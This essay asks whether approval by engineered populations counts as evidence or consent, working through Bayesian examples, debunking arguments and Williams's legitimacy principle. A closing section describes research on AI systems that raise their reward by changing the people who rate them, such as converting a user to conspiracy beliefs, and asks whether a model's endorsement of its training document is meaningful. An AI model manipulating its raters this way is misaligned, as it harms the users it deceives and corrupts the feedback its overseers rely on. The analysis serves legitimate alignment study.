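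The numbers in the following example are invented. A visitor gives a society a probability of 0.5 of being good, and then learns that nearly everyone in it approves of it. Suppose that an undesigned population would approve with probability 0.8 if the society were good and 0.3 if it were bad. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is good rises to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

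The same calculation gives very different results for populations with other histories:

| Population | Chance of approval if the society is good | Chance of approval if it is bad | Probability that it is good, given approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesigned, and partly responsive to how good the society is | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Made to approve either way | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 30 per cent chance that somebody made it to approve either way, otherwise undesigned | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
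| Undesigned, but adapts blindly to its circumstances | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Designed to judge well | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If engineers would have made people approve in either case, the people's approval gives the visitor no evidence. If she only suspects such design, their approval gives her some evidence, but less than it would without the suspicion. In the row with a 30 per cent chance of design, learning that people approve also raises her probability that they were designed from 0.30 to about 0.44, because designed populations approve more often than undesigned ones.

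Blind adaptation weakens approval as evidence nearly as much as design does. People who adapt this way come to like whatever they can't change, as a prisoner may grow fond of his cell, even though nobody planned for them to approve. But engineers might make people who are curious about how others live, hard to flatter, and quick to notice when officials lie. Their approval would be better evidence than that of an ordinary population.

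The argument about approval began with the premise that the designed population's approval doesn't count in favour of its society. As a claim about evidence, this is true if the engineers would have secured approval however bad the society was, but false if they designed people to judge their society well. The argument also assumes that the undesigned twins don't relevantly differ, which has to be checked separately. Accidents may have left the twins as likely as the designed population to approve of a bad society, but we can't infer this merely from the fact that nobody chooses her first values.

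### Design, dissent and numbers

In the table, good and bad societies are equally likely to design their people. That assumption is doubtful, because a government that people would otherwise dislike has more reason to design people who will like it. Suppose that one good society in ten makes its people approve, and that half of all bad societies do. When the visitor learns that a society is one of these, the probability that it is good falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, before she has asked anyone's opinion. Hearing that the people approve doesn't change this probability, because they were designed to approve. She would have less reason for suspicion if the engineers had only wanted fewer knife fights.

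Dissent can be more informative than approval. Suppose each designed person has a 0.99 chance of approving if the society is good and a 0.95 chance if it is bad. One person's approval raises the probability that the society is good from 0.5 to only 0.51, but one person's disapproval lowers it to 0.17. In that case, the delegation should take the tanner's complaint more seriously than his sister's praise, assuming his dissent doesn't come from a random fault in the engineering.

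The approval of thousands of people may be no better evidence than the approval of one if they all got their values from the same source. The most famous argument for trusting larger numbers is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Barrett and Schmidt (2022) mention in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*. According to the theorem, a majority is more likely to be right than any individual under certain conditions. People have to be competent enough, and in the standard version their errors also have to be independent. If three independent witnesses all approved, each with the probabilities in the first row of the table, the visitor's probability would rise from 0.5 to about 0.95. But 10,000 people with values from one design are more like 10,000 clocks set from the same watch, which would all agree even if the watch were wrong. The twins may not be independent witnesses either, if one long drought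 gave all of them their liking for order.

### The same answer from two histories

The approval of the tanner's sister and that of her undesigned twin can differ as evidence even if the two have the same psychology. Both like order, both watch the council, and both would complain if it let the roads fall into chaos. But if the council had been chaotic from the beginning, the sister's engineers would have noticed and given their people a taste for chaos, while the drought would still have given the twin a liking for order.

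A visitor who hears only that people approve therefore needs to know something about their history. The twins' approval suggests that the council has whatever qualities they happen to value, whereas the designed people's approval may show only that their engineers were competent. But if the visitor also knows what both women value and how they respond to what they see, each woman's approval is equally good evidence that the council keeps order, whatever her history.

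The visitor still has to decide whether order is worth having an unelected council and officials who choose everyone's trade. On this question she is now relying on the women's values rather than their eyesight, and neither the engineers' plan nor the drought gives her a reason to trust those values.

### Values with a suspicious history

Philosophers have studied a similar problem about everybody's values. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) adapts an example from Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that you were given a pill designed to make you believe this. The pill would have convinced you no matter what grew there, so you no longer have a good reason for the belief. The discovery doesn't show that the belief is false, and one species of baobab does grow wild in north-western Australia. Philosophers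 call such a discovery an undercutting defeater.

Evolutionary debunkers compare natural selection to the pill. They claim that selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth, and that our values are therefore unjustified. Sharon Street, for example, argues that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce, so our values are extremely unlikely to match those truths.

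The sister's liking for order resembles the belief caused by the pill, and she should lose some confidence in it when she learns why she has it. But an argument as general as Street's also applies to her twin and to the visitor, whose attachment to elections has its own causes. If the visitor accepted the argument but still thought that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, she couldn't conclude that the council is bad, because she would have lost her standard for judging it.

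Narrower debunking arguments cast doubt on only some of a person's values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial benevolence. Similarly, the engineers may have changed only people's feelings about order, and not their kindness or sense of fairness. Designed people could then ask whether it is fair to make a boy a tanner for life because officials are short of tanners. If they still approve after serious reflection on such questions, their approval is worth more than it was before. Dale and Saad point out that only some debunking arguments leave room for correcting values. If the engineers had chosen every value with the council in mind, their people would have no unaffected value to check the others against.

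Street responds that moral facts depend on our attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Nobody worries that history has led us away from the true rules of table manners, because our attitudes determine what the rules are. If morality is like this, designed people's approval may partly make their society good instead of being evidence that it is. But engineers could then apparently make any council good by creating people who like it. A defender of Street's view could reply that moral facts depend on all the attitudes people have after reflection, including the tanner's anger and the visitor's horror, and that engineers may not control those.

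The same worry arises in ordinary life when people tell one another "You only believe that because you're a Christian", or a liberal, or an American. Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that evidence of such influence sometimes undermines a belief, but not always. This is plausible for designed people too. If the sister discovers that her engineers wanted the council to stay in power, she has reason to expect mistakes in the council's favour. But she has reason to trust herself more if she discovers that they wanted her to be a good judge of governments and knew how to produce one. Learning that someone deliberately caused a belief isn't always a reason to give it up, as with arithmetic learned from a teacher.

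### Consent to a power that made you

A person can approve of a government without having consented to it. Nobody votes under the council, so the sister may like it without anyone having asked her permission, and the same is true of her undesigned twin. Consent requires a way to refuse that would make a difference. Suppose the council holds a vote every ten years and would resign if it lost, and it wins each time with 95 per cent of the vote.

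A principle from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) applies to this vote. Williams thinks a state's first task is to provide order, safety and the conditions for cooperation. A reign of terror fails at this because it makes the state one of the dangers from which people need protection. A state that claims authority therefore owes each subject a justification of its power, and the power itself can't be that justification. Williams contrasts this with the Spartans' treatment of the Helots, a people they enslaved and openly regarded as enemies. At least for a time, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the Helots when taking office. The Spartans coerced the Helots but did not claim that the Helots would be wrong to fight back.

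The council claims that resistance would be wrong, so it owes its people a justification even if they never ask for one. Williams notes that coercive power can drill people into accepting it, so their silence doesn't show that they are owed none. His *critical theory principle* is that acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the acceptance is produced by the coercive power that needs justifying. Williams calls the principle sound but thinks it is difficult to decide what "produced by" means.

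The clearest case is indoctrination. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, gives the example of a state that indoctrinates children in compulsory schools. The state backs this schooling with force, since officials can take a child away from parents who refuse to send her. If the state then cites the grown children's loyalty as proof of its right to rule, its argument is circular, because it is using its power to justify that same power.

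Aytac nevertheless thinks that the principle excludes too much, because a state's power over one group can lead another group to accept the state. For instance, citizens may take such pride in their state's rule over a conquered province that they come to think the state legitimate, even though it hasn't dominated them. Aytac concludes that a theory of legitimacy should exclude people's acceptance only when it comes from their own domination, including subtle forms of it. Amanda Greene and Ilaria Cozzaglio, who draw on the sociologist Max Weber, go further. They argue that rulers can be legitimate even if their own power helped create the belief that they are.

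Original design makes the meaning of "produced by" even harder to settle. If the council forces couples to use its engineers, its coercive power has plainly helped to produce their children's loyalty. But suppose it grows the children itself, from cells that donors gave freely. It hasn't threatened anyone, and it can't threaten a person who doesn't exist. On a narrow reading of "coercive power", the principle would then rule out the loyalty of children whom the council indoctrinated but not the loyalty of children whom it built to be loyal, which can't be what Williams wanted.

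If we drop the word "coercive", the principle excludes nearly everybody. Many people would not exist if states had not built roads or ended wars. A woman whose grandparents met while digging a public canal can still consent to her government. A better test would be whether the council used its power to secure acceptance *however badly it governed*. It did if it made people who are incapable of voting against it, but not if it gave them a moderate liking for order and left them free to conclude that it was causing disorder.

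The question of consent is similar to the question of evidence, but not the same. People can validly consent to something foolish, so an electorate doesn't need to be a good judge of governments, but it does need to be able to say no. Suppose a charity, without the council's knowledge, designed people who couldn't vote against the council. The principle wouldn't apply, because the council's power didn't produce their acceptance, but their vote would still be a poor form of consent because they couldn't have refused.

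People also can't consent beforehand to being designed. Barrett and Schmidt discuss the more general problem that future people can't consent to what present states do to them. Tyler John argues that whatever makes a state answerable to its present subjects also makes it answerable to future ones. Ludvig Beckman replies that present governments don't rule over future people, who can repeal any law they inherit. But the power to repeal a law gives future people little protection if a government has made sure they will never want to use it.

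Barrett and Schmidt suggest that a state might appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if someone could ask them. For designed people, the answer depends on which values we imagine them having. They would agree if they had their actual values, because the engineers chose those values so that they would. Without those values, they might be so different that it is unclear whose consent we are imagining. The answer is clearer for the rewritten population, because many of its members disliked the council before they were rewritten and would have refused.

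None of this gives the delegation a right to take over. Williams's principle discounts people's acceptance of a power when that power produced the acceptance, but it doesn't discount their rejection of a different power. If the delegation sent soldiers to remove the council and told the sister that she would be wrong to resist, it would owe her a justification too. It couldn't ignore her objections merely because the council had no good claim to her consent.

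### When somebody replaces your desires

Approval can matter to the people who feel it even if it proves nothing and makes nothing permissible. According to one simple theory, a person's life goes better the more her desires are satisfied, with stronger desires counting for more. If this is right, a government can improve lives either by giving people more of what they want or by creating people who want what it already provides, and the second may take far fewer resources.

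Richard Arneson describes a pill that raises a problem for the theory. He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would instantly remove all these attachments and make him want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. If taking it would make him more satisfied over his lifetime, the simple theory implies that taking it would be best for him, even if he now hates the idea. John Rawls objected that theories of this sort treat us as "bare persons", who would give up any loyalty for more satisfaction.

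In Derek Parfit's version, the new desires themselves are the only benefit. Somebody injects you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. From then on you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and you always have plenty. If welfare is the total of satisfied desires, the injection has improved your life, because each morning adds another strong desire that you can satisfy, but hardly anyone would want to become an addict for this reason.

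One response is that we have reason to satisfy the desires people have, but no reason to create new desires just to satisfy them. On this view, the rewritten population's new contentment doesn't make up for overriding its old desires. The engineers of the designed population overrode nobody's desires, but they can't claim credit for the satisfaction they created either. But once designed people exist, what they want matters as much as what anybody else wants. If abolishing the council would make the sister and her undesigned twin equally miserable, it would be equally bad for both.

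This view needs some qualifications. Parents help children acquire new interests, and nobody objects on behalf of the old ones. A defender can say that a girl who discovers chess was already the kind of person who would enjoy it, so her parents are serving an inclination she had, whereas the rewriting served no such inclination. Arneson, however, thinks that if a friend swallowed the pill in his example by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. If he is right, the rewriting may still have wronged its victims, but we can't say it left them worse off.

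It is also unclear what anyone should do for the rewritten people now. Restoring their old values would defeat their current desires, and the objection to rewriting them was that it defeated the desires they had then. Their old desires are a good reason to condemn whoever rewrote them, but a weaker reason to change them back by force. The case would be different for a man who feared he would be rewritten and had asked his brother in a letter to restore him. Designed people could not have made such a request, because they had no earlier life.

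How much a reform would hurt people depends on what they approve of. The tanner's sister likes order, so she might be just as happy under an elected government that kept it. Her neighbour approves of whatever the council decides, so he or she would accept elections as soon as the council ordered them. People engineered to love only this council would suffer most if they lost it. Their approval is nearly worthless as evidence, but the harm they would suffer is the strongest reason for a reformer to go slowly.

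### Machines that can change their judges

Computer scientists have formalised a closely related problem. Developers usually train an AI system to act in ways that people rate highly, but the system's behaviour may change the people who rate it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by letting a person's "cognitive state" change over time. This state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines how the person scores each of the system's actions.

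In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea and scores the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores every later exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him. Bob's original self would want the system never to show him such material, while his converted self would want it always to do so, so no course of action is best by both standards.

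Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system and find a flaw in each. If only Bob's final opinion counts, nothing stops the system from changing him. If only his initial opinion counts, and he starts as a believer, the system will push him back toward belief whenever he begins to doubt. It could instead use the opinions that Bob would have developed without it, but these may be bad too, and it would have no incentive to help him improve on them. Limiting the system to its next action doesn't remove the problem, because some influence serves the system's goal immediately. And if the designers pick one version of Bob as the correct judge, they have to defend their choice.

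The most cautious goal allows the system to act only if every version of Bob that it could bring about would like the result at least as much as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it chooses one that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues add that the mathematics alone can't always identify the right goal. If we replace the conspiracy theories in the story with something admirable, the same numbers can describe an influence we would welcome.

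Original design is harder still, because several of these goals compare what happens with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. If the engineers had done nothing, there would have been no designed people to ask. If the outcome were judged by people's initial opinions, the engineers would get a perfect score, because they chose those opinions. The visitor could use the correct values instead, but she would have to know what they are.

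Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, already faces a version of this difficulty. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company hopes Claude will have, and the company also hopes Claude will genuinely endorse the document's values after careful reflection. Anthropic collects comments from current models and wants to know if Claude comes to disagree. It also raises the question of what sort of consent Claude can give to research on it and to the way training shapes it. If training on such a document tends to produce agreement with it, agreement is weak evidence that the document is right, and disagreement that survives the training deserves more attention.

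With machines, at least, a developer could measure how much the approval depends on the quality of the training document. It could train otherwise similar models on a deliberately worse document, in a controlled setting, and ask for their considered opinion of it. If they endorsed it as warmly as other models endorse the better one, their approval would belong in the row of the table where the visitor stays at 0.5.
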